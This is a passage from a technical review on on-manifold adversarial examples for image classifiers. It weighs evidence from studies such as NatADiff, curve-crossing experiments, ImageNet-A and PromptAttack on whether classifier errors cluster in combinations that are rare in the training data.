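| Classifier push alone, similar target | 99.9% | 38.9% | 92.7 |
| DiffAttack | 92.5% | 41.6% | 76.8 |
| NatADiff, random target | 96.9% | 51.8% | 77.3 |
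| NatADiff, similar target | 99.3% | 64.3% | 95.9 |

NatADiff transfers far better than the pixel attack, but unaltered photographs are the wrong baseline for generated pictures. If the classifier push adds only faint noise, and faint noise hardly transfers, then the attack probably didn't cause most of the 31.4% in the third row. The other classifiers would have mislabelled those pictures anyway, perhaps because the diffusion model generated the wrong thing or because they are less accurate on synthetic pictures.

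Results from two defences that disrupt faint noise support this reading. One defence averages the classifier's predictions over cropped, rotated and grey copies of the picture, which cut ResNet-50's error on these pictures from 99.6% to 35.2%. The other, DiffPure, adds random noise to the picture and removes it with a diffusion model, which cut the error to 35.0%. With the faint noise disrupted, ResNet-50's error is close to that of classifiers that weren't attacked. NatADiff's advantage with random targets is therefore more like 20 percentage points than 46, which is still substantial.

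Some of NatADiff's success also depends on fine detail. DiffPure cut ResNet-50's error from 96.9% to 56.3% on the random-target pictures and from 99.3% to 71.3% on the similar-target ones. Since DiffPure sometimes damages pictures and causes new errors, these figures may understate how many of the original errors it removed.

Averaging over transformations seems to help. When Collins and colleagues switched it off for random targets, the average error of the other eight classifiers fell from 51.8% to 42.4%.

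The last column of the table is less convincing. Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures how much two sets of images differ in the features that a standard network computes from them, so a lower value means the sets are more similar. ImageNet-A is a set of real photographs that classifiers get wrong. Collins and colleagues conclude that NatADiff's pictures resemble natural errors more closely than those made with the classifier push alone. That is true for random targets, where NatADiff scores 77.3 and the classifier push alone scores 92.4. But the similar-target version, which transfers best from ResNet-50, scores 95.9, slightly worse than unaltered photographs.

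DiffAttack has an FID of 76.8 even though it makes only limited changes to existing photographs. Collins and colleagues attribute this to the photographs it starts from, but those score 94.7 in their table, so they can't be the explanation. The altered pictures may move closer to ImageNet-A simply because they confuse the network that computes the features, as the photographs in ImageNet-A also tend to do. If so, a low FID is weak evidence that pictures are realistic.

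### What would count as evidence of membership?

The strongest evidence comes from FONTS, where the researchers built the manifold themselves. Every realistic image in FONTS is the output of a known program, so searching the program's settings always gives an image on the manifold. Stutz and colleagues also trained learned generators on FONTS so they could compare an approximate manifold with the true one. Some results from these generators were visibly wrong, including an irregular "A" that the program would not have drawn. For photographs of celebrities' faces, they acknowledge that most of their on-manifold examples were not very realistic.

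Lee and Lee (2026), in *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold*, tested diffusion models on a known manifold, a pair of crossed lines in a 512-dimensional space. They studied classifier guidance in general rather than attacks, but the method is similar. In both, a classifier pushes the sample towards a chosen class during denoising. They counted a generated point as on the manifold if it lay as close to a line as 95% of the real data did.

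The share of guided points that stayed on the manifold depended on what the model was trained to predict. It was 93.3% for models that predicted the clean data directly, 21.5% for those that predicted the difference between data and noise, and 0.5% for those that predicted the noise.

The noise-predicting models fail because they magnify their own errors when they estimate the clean picture. Suppose a noisy picture is t parts clean picture and 1 − t parts noise. To estimate the clean picture, the model subtracts 1 − t times its noise estimate and divides by t, which multiplies any error in that estimate by (1 − t)/t. Early in the process, when t is 0.05, this factor is 19. The classifier then computes its push from a badly distorted picture, and small errors at this stage can carry the result off the manifold before the model has settled on a picture.

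Classifier accuracy can't show whether a picture is on the manifold, because a picture off the manifold can still get the desired label. Lee and Lee compared guided pictures of 143 bird species from two models, one that predicted noise and one that predicted clean images. At the same classifier accuracy of about 26.6%, the noise-predicting model's pictures had an FID of 38.1 to real photographs of the species, compared with 32.9 for the other model (lower is closer). Of the 17 papers on guidance that Lee and Lee surveyed, only two used a measure that could detect departures from the manifold.

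NatADiff relies on a noise-predicting model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, so it may be prone to the same problem. As a precaution, it leaves out the classifier's guidance during the noisiest steps and limits its strength. Even so, many pictures contained obvious artefacts when Collins and colleagues used random targets to attack ViT-H, the largest classifier they tested. They acknowledge that these artefacts inflated the success rate.

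The manifold of real images is unknown, but researchers can estimate how far an image lies from it. Stutz and colleagues did this for handwritten characters by finding the 50 training images nearest to the original, forming the flat space that passes through them, and measuring the altered image's distance from that space. As expected, on-manifold examples were closer than regular adversarial examples. But the flat space also contains blends of the 50 images that nobody would write, so a short distance is weaker evidence that an image is on the manifold than a long distance is that it is off it.

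Human judgement is better suited to checking a picture's label than to detecting hidden noise, which is designed to go unnoticed by people. Collins and colleagues showed 22 people 60 NatADiff pictures each, limited to 148 easily recognised classes. The participants reported the true class in 91% of cases, the target class in 7% and neither in 2%. So in about 9% of cases, a classifier that rejected the intended label may have been right, but the attack success rate counts it as fooled.

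Transfer is useful evidence because faint pixel noise rarely fools other classifiers, so an example that fools many of them probably contains something more substantial. But transfer can also improve because the image now shows a real object of the target class, such as a banana, and its original label has become wrong. As Collins and colleagues raised μ from 0 to 0.5, the average error of the eight other classifiers rose from 46.7% to 65.9%. At the higher settings, some pictures showed both classes side by side and others showed only the target class.

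Arguing convincingly that an image is on the manifold therefore takes several kinds of evidence. If people agree on the label, the error remains after attempts to remove faint noise, and other classifiers make the same error, then hidden noise or a changed label is unlikely to be the cause. The image might still be unrealistic in a way that affects classifiers but not people, and only a comparison with real photographs of similar scenes could rule that out.

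### Anchoring pixel attacks to the manifold

Some recent work uses the manifold to help attacks transfer between classifiers, without trying to produce new scenes. Liu, Guo and Gao (2026), in *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds*, argue that pixel attacks transfer badly because they drift off the manifold. They suggest that different classifiers tend to have similar decision boundaries near the manifold. Further away, where no classifier had training data, the boundaries differ, and an attack exploits quirks of one network.

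To fix this, they pass the altered image through an "anchoring" operation each time before the attacked classifier evaluates it. This is meant to remove changes that move the image off the manifold and keep those that affect its content. They also choose the starting point of the search so that the attack works on several slightly different versions of the classifier. Across 16 attack configurations against ResNet-50, the average success rate on 12 other classifiers rose from 22.52% to 39.28%.

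However, these are not on-manifold adversarial examples. The default anchoring operation resizes the image, which smooths out fine noise but doesn't use a model of what realistic images look like. The final output is a photograph with each pixel changed by at most 0.03 of the brightness range, and the attack doesn't apply the operation to that output. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that resizing is a low-compute approximation to the ideal operation.

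The results support the idea that changes which survive smoothing are more likely to affect many classifiers, as NatADiff's averaging over transformations also suggests, but they don't show that the manifold is the reason. Using diffusion models as the anchoring operation raised success by a further four or five percentage points and took much more computation. Closeness to the manifold could explain this gain, but a diffusion model may just be a better noise filter.

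### Scenes that a generator cannot draw

A generator may cover only part of the manifold even if all its outputs are realistic, because it tends to have the same gaps as its training images. If hardly any of the bus pictures show a blizzard at night, the generator may draw that scene badly or not at all. A latent search is therefore least reliable for rare combinations, which matters particularly for the idea that errors cluster there.

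A generator trained on a larger, different dataset can partly avoid the problem. Stable Diffusion was trained on images from across the internet, so it can combine things that rarely appear together in ImageNet. But such an image may lie off ImageNet's manifold, in which case a classifier that mislabels it would be failing under distribution shift.

Guidance can narrow the range further. In Lee and Lee's bird experiment, strong guidance made a noise-predicting model repeatedly generate birds in similar poses against plain dark backgrounds. An attack with the same tendency would find many versions of a few errors and miss others.

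The kinds of error a search finds therefore depend on the generator as well as the classifier. If a search finds no misclassified images of buses in blizzards, the classifier may handle such scenes well, or the generator may be unable to produce them.

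## How much adversarial vulnerability lies on the manifold?

Three studies from 2018 to 2022 each attacked a classifier in two ways, by changing pixels freely and by moving along the manifold, and reached different conclusions. Stutz and colleagues found that the two attacks expose largely separate weaknesses. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, found that attacks along the manifold caused less than a twentieth as many extra errors as attacks on pixels. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, concluded that attacks along the manifold are more powerful.

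The clearest evidence comes from artificial images, because the researchers who made them know the manifold exactly.

### Letters from a known program

Stutz and colleagues trained five small networks at each training-set size, from 250 to 40,000 images, and averaged the results. They used their computer-drawn FONTS letters and three ordinary datasets: EMNIST (handwritten characters), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CelebA (celebrities' faces, which the networks classified as male or female). The pixel attack could change every pixel by up to 0.3 of the brightness range and ran from five random starts on each of 1,000 test images. The latent attack ran on 2,500 test images.

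To see where the pixel attacks ended up, Stutz and colleagues took each altered letter and searched for the closest letter that the program could draw in the same font. They almost always got the original letter back. The altered image was therefore about as far from the manifold as from the original letter, which means the attack had left the manifold at nearly a right angle.

They attribute this to training, which makes the loss small all along the manifold. Moving along the manifold therefore barely changes the loss, and the loss increases fastest in a direction that points off the manifold. The argument assumes that the loss is constant on the manifold near the image. This can't be true everywhere, because the same paper describes adversarial examples on the manifold.

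The right angle shows that pixel attacks leave the manifold, but it doesn't show that classifiers are weaker in that direction. Even a completely random change to the pixels would leave the manifold at about 85 degrees. Once the letter and font are fixed, the program has six settings left (two for position, two for shear, one for size and one for rotation), so the manifold around a letter has six dimensions in a space of 784. A random change would have less than 1% of its squared length along those six dimensions.

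Measuring how much adversarial vulnerability lies on the manifold requires comparing changes of equal size along the manifold and away from it. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) describes such a test. The researchers restricted every step of a pixel attack to move either along a local estimate of the manifold or off it. The off-manifold attacks found adversarial examples much closer to the original image than the on-manifold attacks did, and almost as close as unrestricted attacks. So an attacker who can make only small pixel changes does better by moving off the manifold.

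Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, made a similar comparison using random noise on CIFAR-10. They estimated the manifold's directions with an autoencoder and measured how much noise along and off the manifold changed a network's output. Ordinary networks were more sensitive to noise off the manifold than to noise of the same size along it. As robustness training got stronger, off-manifold sensitivity fell, while on-manifold sensitivity stayed about the same until the training was very strong. At that point on-manifold sensitivity fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply.

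That drop need not contradict the idea that on-manifold robustness goes with good generalisation, because the two studies measure different things. Srinivas and colleagues count any change in output as a lack of robustness, even when the image has changed in a way that should affect the answer. A network that ignores real changes in content is bound to make more mistakes. Stutz and colleagues try to count a change in output only when the true label stays the same.

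### Test error and the two attacks

As Stutz and colleagues added training images, the test error and the success rate of latent attacks fell together. The success rate of pixel attacks barely changed, except in adversarially trained networks. They found the same pattern with other network designs, with a different attack algorithm, and with adversarial examples made for one network and tested on another.

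A cap of 0.3 is so large that pixel attacks may succeed on nearly every image whatever the training set, which would hide any improvement. Stutz and colleagues partly address this possible ceiling effect with the CelebA networks, where they also measured the average size of the change that the attack made. They reached the same conclusion with that measure.

The link between test error and latent attacks was clearest for FONTS and EMNIST. It was weaker for Fashion-MNIST, which Stutz and colleagues attribute to their generator, because its images weren't close enough to the real images that the networks misclassified. On CelebA, latent attacks also became less successful as test error fell, even though most of the resulting faces were unrealistic. The theory can't explain the CelebA pattern, because an unrealistic face isn't a generalisation error. Perhaps networks trained on more faces handle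 odd ones better.

### Curves with labels that a program can check

Kindermans and Staats designed a task with exact labels and almost unlimited data. Each image is a grey 60 × 60 drawing of a curve, and the classifier has to decide whether the curve crosses itself. A program turns a latent code of 1,200 numbers into 100 points, computes the label from them, and draws the image.

Both classes share a single manifold here, and the true boundary between them runs through it. A latent attack can therefore turn a crossing curve into a non-crossing one, but the program can then recompute the true label. If that label has changed and the classifier predicts the new one, the classifier is right. Stutz and colleagues had no such check because they treated each class as a separate manifold.

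The classifier was a ResNet-34, a standard image network, trained on 66 million images using each image once. It reached 98.75% accuracy on new curves. The same network reached 89.35% when trained on about 33,000 images and 97.95% when trained on about two million.

The table gives the main results. The size of an attack here is its norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

| Training and attack | Accuracy | Error |
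|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no attack | 98.75% | 1.25% |
| Ordinary training, strongest latent attack (norm 0.075) | 94.8% | 5.2% |
| Ordinary training, pixel attack (norm 0.15) | 12.86% | 87.14% |
| Training with pixel noise, pixel attack (norm 0.15) | 92.84% | 7.16% |

The latent attack added about 4 percentage points of error and the pixel attack about 86. The pixel attack was also very faint. A perturbation with a norm of 0.15, spread evenly over the 3,600 pixels, would change each one by 0.0025 of the brightness range, less than one of the usual 255 steps.

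Even so, the latent attack quadrupled the error rate, so on-manifold robustness and test accuracy come apart in this nearly ideal case too.

The figure of 94.8% probably also overstates the network's robustness. Kindermans and Staats tried nine sizes of latent attack, and accuracy went back up at the larger ones. A perfect attack would never do worse with a larger budget, because a larger budget still allows every smaller change. But this search only pushes the image away from its original label. With a large budget, it often moves the curve across the true boundary, where the classifier's new answer is correct, or makes the curve easier to classify. A search that directly targeted mismatches between the classifier's answer and the recomputed label would probably find more errors, though it would have to find far more to close the gap with the pixel attack.

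Latent and pixel attacks also produce different kinds of error. Kindermans and Staats measured the difficulty of an image by the smallest latent change they could find that altered its true label. They guided this search with a network trained on a different family of curves, to reduce the chance that it would make the same mistakes as the tested classifier. A change of less than 0.01875 was enough to alter the true label of 6% of typical images, compared with 53% of the images that the classifier got wrong without any attack. Errors from latent attacks lay closer to the true boundary than typical images, though not as close as these ordinary test errors. Errors from pixel attacks lay no closer than typical images, and included curves with large, obvious loops.

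So most of the on-manifold errors in this experiment were hard cases that a person might also need to look at twice. Combinations missing from the training data are a different cause, and could still produce errors in other datasets.

Collins and colleagues report a result that looks similar for ImageNet. In their plots of ResNet-50 features, NatADiff images formed clusters between the true class and the attack's target class. But NatADiff is designed to steer images towards the overlap of two classes, and the features came from the network under attack, so the plots are weak evidence of where such errors occur naturally.

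### Thickening the manifold with noise

If pixel attacks work because the classifier was never trained on images off the manifold, training it on such images should help. Kindermans and Staats trained another network on curves with random noise added to every pixel. This in effect thickens the manifold to include a region around each clean image. The noise had a typical norm of 4.8, or 32 times the size of the pixel attack.

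The error rate under the pixel attack fell from 87.14% to 7.16%. The remaining errors lay close to the true boundary, much like ordinary test errors. Kindermans and Staats take this as support for the off-manifold explanation. The results do fit it, but noise training also makes a network less sensitive to small changes in general, so the experiment can't fully separate the two explanations.

They also tested larger images, drawing the same kind of curve at 120 × 120 pixels, which leaves the manifold's dimension unchanged but quadruples the number of pixels. Generalisation and on-manifold robustness both improved, with clean accuracy rising to 99.59% and accuracy under the strongest latent attack rising to 98.62%. Yet the ordinary network became more vulnerable to pixel attacks, as one would expect from a theorem about two-layer networks by Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic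 Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*.

Noise training helped with the larger images too, but somewhat less. At the same average change per pixel, accuracy was 88.52% on the larger images and 92.84% on the smaller ones. The space around the manifold grows very quickly with the number of pixels, and Kindermans and Staats don't expect noise training to keep up indefinitely.

### Attacks through learned generators

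Xiao and colleagues worked with MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. They attacked using an autoencoder that takes the class as an extra input. Their "ImageNet" figures come from *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness* (Lin, Lau and colleagues, 2020) and are for OM-ImageNet, a much smaller dataset.

Lin and colleagues built OM-ImageNet from ten broad classes of ImageNet, with 69,480 training images and 7,200 test images. They trained StyleGAN, an image generator, on the training images, then replaced every image in both sets with the closest image the generator could produce. All the images in OM-ImageNet therefore lie exactly on the generator's manifold, as do all the images produced by latent attacks.

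The table shows accuracy with no attack, under a pixel attack and under a latent attack. "Adversarial" means training on pixel attacks.

| Images | Training | No attack | Pixel attack | Latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 98.82% | 3.92% | 10.74% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 98.73% | 95.51% | 15.53% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 91.80% | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 80.72% | 50.18% | 8.51% |
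| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 67.26% | 7.31% | 0.34% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial | 50.85% | 27.27% | 4.18% |
| OM-ImageNet | Ordinary | 74.72% | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| OM-ImageNet | Adversarial | 73.31% | 38.88% | 7.23% |

These numbers only partly support the conclusion of Xiao and colleagues. With ordinary training, the latent attack was stronger on the two CIFAR datasets, but the pixel attack was stronger on MNIST and very slightly stronger on OM-ImageNet. With adversarial training, the latent attack was stronger on every dataset, but the comparison favours it because those networks had trained against pixel attacks of the same size.

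The table is better evidence that the two weaknesses are separate. On MNIST, adversarial training raised accuracy under the pixel attack from 3.92% to 95.51%, but under the latent attack only from 10.74% to 15.53%. The latent attack was the same before and after training, so this comparison doesn't depend on how latent and pixel budgets compare. Lin and colleagues found the reverse on OM-ImageNet, where training on latent attacks left the network with almost no robustness to pixel attacks.

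### The eigenspace test

Xiao and colleagues also tried to give both attacks the same pixel budget, using eigenspace attacks on CIFAR-10. They ranked the 3,072 directions (eigenvectors) by how much the images vary along each, then treated the top directions as on-manifold and the bottom ones as off-manifold. An ordinary network's accuracy was 12% when the attack could use only the top 500 directions, 22% when it could use only the bottom 500, and 5.27% when it could use all of them.

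This appears to contradict the equal-size comparisons by Srinivas and colleagues and in the dimpled manifold paper, which found networks more vulnerable off the manifold. The likely reason is that 500 directions are far too many to represent the manifold. Estimates of the intrinsic dimension of CIFAR-10 range from 13 to 26, so most changes within the top 500 directions still leave the manifold. The test compares the directions in which images vary most with those in which they vary least, and attacks can be effective in either.

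The result for the adversarially trained network is harder to interpret because the published figures conflict. The text gives accuracies of 58.74% and 66.43% for attacks within 1,000 directions, and assigns the lower figure to the bottom directions. That would make the off-manifold attack the stronger one, the opposite of what Xiao and colleagues conclude, so they probably swapped the labels.

Other figures in the same experiment look wrong too. The same network reportedly kept 73.22% accuracy against an unrestricted attack. An unrestricted attack can make any change that a restricted one can, so with the same budget it should lower accuracy at least as much. The paper also reports higher clean accuracy for the adversarially trained network (95.71%) than for the ordinary one (92.14%), which reverses the usual pattern. This part of the study deserves little weight until someone replicates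 it.

The paper's theory doesn't support the general claim about strength either. Xiao and colleagues show that, in a model where the data exactly fill a flat subspace, an unrestricted attack can raise the loss without limit, while an attack within the subspace raises it by a finite amount.

### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the attack budgets. A latent change of 0.3 is not comparable to a pixel change of 0.3, so a latent attack can look weak or strong depending on the budget researchers choose. For MNIST, Xiao and colleagues allowed a change of 1 in a code of ten numbers, while Stutz and colleagues allowed only 0.3 in a code of the same length. In autoencoders of this type, the numbers in the code usually have a standard deviation of about 1, so a change of 1 can alter a digit considerably.

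Large moves are more likely to change the true label. Xiao and colleagues rely on the class input to prevent this, which isn't a complete safeguard, and they didn't recompute labels. If a move turned a 4 into a 9, a classifier that correctly answered 9 would count as fooled. In the curve experiment, at least 6% of typical curves can cross the true boundary with a latent change a quarter the size of the strongest attack. Without recomputed labels, every such crossing that the classifier labelled correctly would have counted as an error, which could have more than doubled the measured error of 5.2%.

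The quality of the generator matters most for CIFAR, the only case where latent attacks clearly beat pixel attacks on ordinary networks. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their CIFAR-10 autoencoder isn't good enough and that small changes to the latent code blur the picture. A network that has only seen sharp photographs may well fail on blurred ones, but blurring a photograph doesn't create a new scene, and the blurred pictures may be off the manifold. The comparison doesn't include a control with equally blurred but unattacked pictures, which would show how much of the damage comes from the blur.

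None of this fully explains OM-ImageNet, where accuracy fell from 74.72% to 0.26% although every attacked image lay on the generator's manifold by construction. Label changes may contribute, since a single generator covers all ten classes and only a small cap on the latent change keeps the label fixed. The definition of the manifold also matters, because Lin and colleagues attack StyleGAN's intermediate code and count every image the generator can produce from such a code as on-manifold. StyleGAN may almost never produce some of these codes by itself, so an attacked image can be on this manifold and still be extremely improbable.

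The amount of training data is probably a large part of the explanation too. Kindermans and Staats used more than 900 times as many training images as Lin and colleagues, for a task with much less visual variety. Their network misclassified 1.25% of unattacked images, compared with about 25% for the ordinary OM-ImageNet network. If on-manifold errors become rarer as test error falls, as Stutz and colleagues found, latent attacks should succeed far more often on OM-ImageNet.

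The most plausible reading is that on-manifold vulnerability is large when the data are sparse relative to the variety of images, and shrinks as the data become denser. Vulnerability to pixel attacks doesn't shrink in the same way. But this reading combines results from very different tasks. None of the three studies tests it directly, which would require varying the amount of data for realistic scenes and checking the label after every attack.

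### Later measurements

More recent work has measured how much of the space off the manifold a network fills with confident answers. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, collected images to which a network assigns a given class with more than 90% confidence. They started from random static and adjusted the pixels until the confidence passed that threshold. They then estimated in how many directions the resulting images vary, using the participation ratio:

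(sum of the variances)² / (sum of the squared variances)

Each variance is measured along one eigenvector of the collected images. If the images vary equally in 20 directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 20.

The ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a single class. The images that the network classified as cats with high confidence mostly looked like static. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower ratios, but even the most robust had a ratio of about 250.

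The ratio measures how widely the images spread, not their dimension in the strict sense. A network's confidence changes continuously with the pixels, so the set of images that it confidently labels has all 3,072 dimensions for every network. The search starts from static, and a small change is enough to make an ordinary network confident, so the images keep nearly all the variety of the static. A high ratio therefore mainly reflects how close almost any input is to one that the network confidently assigns to the wrong class. It doesn't estimate how many realistic images the network gets wrong.

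*GeoDetect* (2026) studies CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text, using photographs from ImageNet-V2, a newer test set for ImageNet. Pixel attacks pushed CLIP's internal representations of the photographs in directions that are rare for clean photographs. This agrees with what Stutz and colleagues found for letters, except that the manifold here is made up of internal representations, not images.

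## Do on-manifold errors come from combinations that are rare in the training data?

The curve experiment does not show whether on-manifold errors in photographs cluster in combinations that are rare in the training data, which is the account's second claim. A plausible mechanism supports this claim, and several experiments fit it. However, many of them don't include a count of the training images that contain each combination, and rare pictures are often harder to classify for other reasons.

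### How rarity could cause errors

If a share pᵢ of the training images shows circumstance i, and the average loss on those images is Lᵢ, then the quantity that training lowers is:

average loss = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + pₙLₙ

Each circumstance therefore counts in proportion to its frequency. Suppose snowy nights make up 0.1% of the images and the loss is the same everywhere. Halving the loss on snowy nights lowers the average loss by only 0.05%. If the same change to the weights raises the loss on all other images by 0.1%, the average loss rises.

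Large networks can often fit every training image, so they don't always face this trade-off. But a handful of examples still leaves much of a classifier's behaviour undetermined. Fan and Yezzi illustrate this by fitting curves to a function that jumps from 0 to 1 at 0.5. One training set had 40,000 points between 0.4 and 0.6. The other had 20,000 points below 0.1 and 20,000 above 0.9, so the jump could be anywhere in the gap. The fitted curves had different shapes, although the function and the number of points were the same. They conclude that dataset bias is intrinsic to this way of learning and not simply a result of too little data.

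Combinations become rare quickly as attributes are added. If each of five attributes independently takes an unusual value in one image out of ten, all five are unusual in only one image out of 100,000. A dataset can therefore contain many images of snow, of night scenes and of buses, but almost none of buses on snowy nights.

Rare combinations can cause errors in two ways. The classifier may have seen too few buses on snowy nights to recognise one. It may also have learned a spurious cue. If most vehicles photographed in snow are snowploughs, a classifier can lower its loss by treating snow as evidence for "snowplough", and it then fails on a bus in snow. A spurious cue pushes errors towards a particular class, which scarcity alone gives no reason to expect.

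### An invented example

The invented numbers in this table show how a classifier can have a low test error even though a search finds errors on most scenes.

| Circumstance | Share of images | Error rate | Contribution to test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 90% | 2% | 1.80 points |
| Clear night | 8% | 10% | 0.80 points |
| Snowy day | 1.9% | 15% | 0.29 points |
| Snowy night | 0.1% | 40% | 0.04 points |

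The test error is the sum of the last column, about 2.9%. Now suppose an attacker can produce all four versions of any scene, for example the same bus at the same stop in each circumstance. If failures in the four versions are independent, the share of scenes with at least one error is:

1 − 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.60 ≈ 55%

Real failures wouldn't be independent, because a bus half hidden behind a tree is harder to recognise in any weather. The search would succeed on 40% of scenes if every scene that failed in an easier circumstance also failed in the harder ones, and on 67% if no scene failed in more than one. All of these figures are far above 2.9%.

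The share of errors that comes from rare combinations depends on how the errors are found. Snowy nights have 20 times the error rate of clear days and account for most of the errors the search finds. But they produce only about 1.4% of the errors on an ordinary test set, while clear days produce 62%. A test set of 10,000 images would contain about ten snowy nights and four errors on them, too few to measure the error rate well.

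The example assumes that error rises with rarity. Both this assumption and the further claim that rarity causes the errors need evidence from real classifiers.

### A minivan mistaken for a snowplough

Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023) searched for such combinations in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*. Their method, PromptAttack, searches over written descriptions instead of pixels or latent codes. A tester lists attributes and their possible values, an image generator produces pictures for each combination, and the classifier labels them.

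Explicit descriptions matter because image generators also underrepresent some combinations. Metzen and colleagues defined 100 combinations of car colour, car type and background, then asked Stable Diffusion for "an image of a car". The least common combination made up less than 0.01% of the pictures. When they named the combinations in the prompts, each one made up more than 0.5%, compared with 1% for an even spread.

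In their main experiment, they varied the viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background of a minivan, which gave 18,720 combinations. They tested 1,230 of these, chosen so that every combination of values for any three attributes appeared at least once, and drew 16 pictures of each.

One of the worst combinations was a small orange minivan seen from behind in front of a snowy forest. The widely used classifier ViT-B/16 labelled 300 out of 1,000 such pictures "snowplough". When Metzen and colleagues changed only one attribute of a neutral picture at a time, the classifier consistently labelled it "minivan", so testing single changes would have missed the problem.

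They suggest that snowy forests appear more often behind snowploughs than behind minivans, that snowploughs are more often orange, and that a rear view hides the place where a plough blade would be. The snow and the colour are spurious cues, but the rear view removes information that would help anyone tell the two vehicles apart. So even this example, which fits the account unusually well, combines dataset bias with a picture that is somewhat harder to read.

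Metzen and colleagues give evidence that the pictures really showed minivans. A classifier called ConvNeXt-B labelled only 1% of them "snowplough", compared with 25% for an older network, VGG16. If the generator had drawn snowploughs, ConvNeXt-B would presumably have recognised them. Metzen and colleagues also found 16 real photographs that matched the description, of which ConvNeXt-B labelled six "snowplough" and VGG16 labelled eight. The error therefore isn't peculiar to generated pictures, but the sample is too small to give a useful rate. Six out of 16 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 65%.

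Metzen and colleagues assumed that orange minivans are rare in ImageNet but didn't count them. A rough calculation suggests that rarity alone can't explain the errors. ImageNet has about 1,280 training images per class, so at least 93% of the 18,720 minivan combinations must be missing from it, and absence doesn't distinguish the orange minivan from most of the others. The orange minivan causes errors because its unusual features are typical of another class.

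### Photographs chosen because a classifier failed

The best-known collection of realistic failures is ImageNet-A, which contains 7,500 unaltered photographs. To build it for *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues downloaded pictures of 200 ImageNet classes from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist. They discarded every picture that a ResNet-50 labelled correctly on any of ten crops, and every picture for which it gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. They then limited how often each kind of confusion could appear and made the final selection by hand. For the dragonfly class, they started with 81,413 pictures and kept 80.

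DenseNet-121, which was not used to select the photographs in ImageNet-A, classified about 2% of them correctly. Ordinary classifiers usually get more than 90% right on standard ImageNet pictures of the same classes. Newer models do far better on ImageNet-A, and by 2025 the strongest models trained on captioned web pictures got roughly 90% right.

That improvement fits the idea that the original failures came from gaps in ImageNet, because web-scale collections cover many more combinations. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) gives some reason to credit the data, since it found that CLIP's apparent robustness to sketches and other artistic renditions often came from similar pictures in its training set. But the newer models are also larger and designed differently, so we can't tell how much of the rise from 2% to about 90% came from filling those gaps.

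Hendrycks and colleagues attribute many of the failures to the "long tail of scene configurations", the many kinds of scene that each occur rarely. After looking through tens of thousands of candidates, they describe classifiers that associate snow with shovels, hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, and leafy branches with capuchin monkeys. These associations look spurious. But we can't conclude from images selected this way that rare combinations fail more often than common ones. Hendrycks and colleagues kept only 80 of 81,413 dragonfly pictures, so the selected pictures would be rare whether or not the failures had anything to do with unusual scenes.

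One of their own examples fits the rarity account badly. In a video of a swimming alligator, the classifier's answer changed erratically from frame to frame. Neighbouring frames show the same animal in the same water, so they must be about equally rare. Rarity therefore can't explain why the classifier failed on one frame and not the next, though it might explain why it was unreliable on the scene as a whole.

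Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024) argue in *Err on the Side of Texture* that classifiers mislabel ImageNet-A photographs because the photographs contain textures that the classifiers associate with the wrong class, such as a honeycomb-like pattern on something that isn't a honeycomb. They report that more than 90% of the photographs have a texture other than the one most typical of their true class.

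This figure is much weaker evidence than it sounds because of how the researchers identified the textures. They gave a classifier 362,880 computer-generated images of 56 textures and recorded which objects it reported. They then matched each photograph to the texture that had produced the most similar pattern of answers. If the classifier labels a photograph "honeycomb", the method will tend to pick a texture that the classifier also labels "honeycomb". So when the classifier is wrong, the chosen texture is almost guaranteed not to match the true class.

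Hoak and colleagues compared their method with human judgement. Given four options, ten participants chose the same texture as the method 61% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. But those photographs came from the standard ImageNet validation set, where the classifier is usually right, so the check doesn't address the circularity. The experiment with isolated textures is more convincing. ResNet-50 gave an object label with more than 96% confidence to over 25,000 images that contained only texture. Texture alone can clearly produce a confident label, so textures could act as spurious cues, but the share of ImageNet-A failures they cause remains unknown.

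### Counting concepts and combinations

Models such as CLIP learn from captioned pictures, so researchers can measure rarity directly by counting words in the captions. CLIP can also classify a picture without further training by choosing the class name that best matches it.

*Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) counted how often ImageNet's classes appear in the captions of LAION-400M, a set of 400 million captioned web pictures. Each tenfold increase in a class's frequency went with about the same gain in accuracy, though some frequent classes still scored low. Showing the model rare concepts more often during training raised its accuracy on them and lowered it very little on common ones, which suggests that frequency itself affects accuracy.

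That result concerns single concepts. The account is about combinations, and a rare combination often contains a rare object, so a fair test has to separate the two. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, do this with pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(a, b) = log [ p(a, b) / ( p(a) × p(b) ) ]

Here p(a) and p(b) measure how often each word appears, and p(a, b) measures how often they appear together. PMI is zero if the two words occur together as often as they would by chance, and negative if they do so less often. In the invented example, 8.1% of images show night and 2% show snow, so by chance 0.162% of images would show snowy nights. The actual share is 0.1%, which gives a PMI of about −0.48 with natural logarithms.

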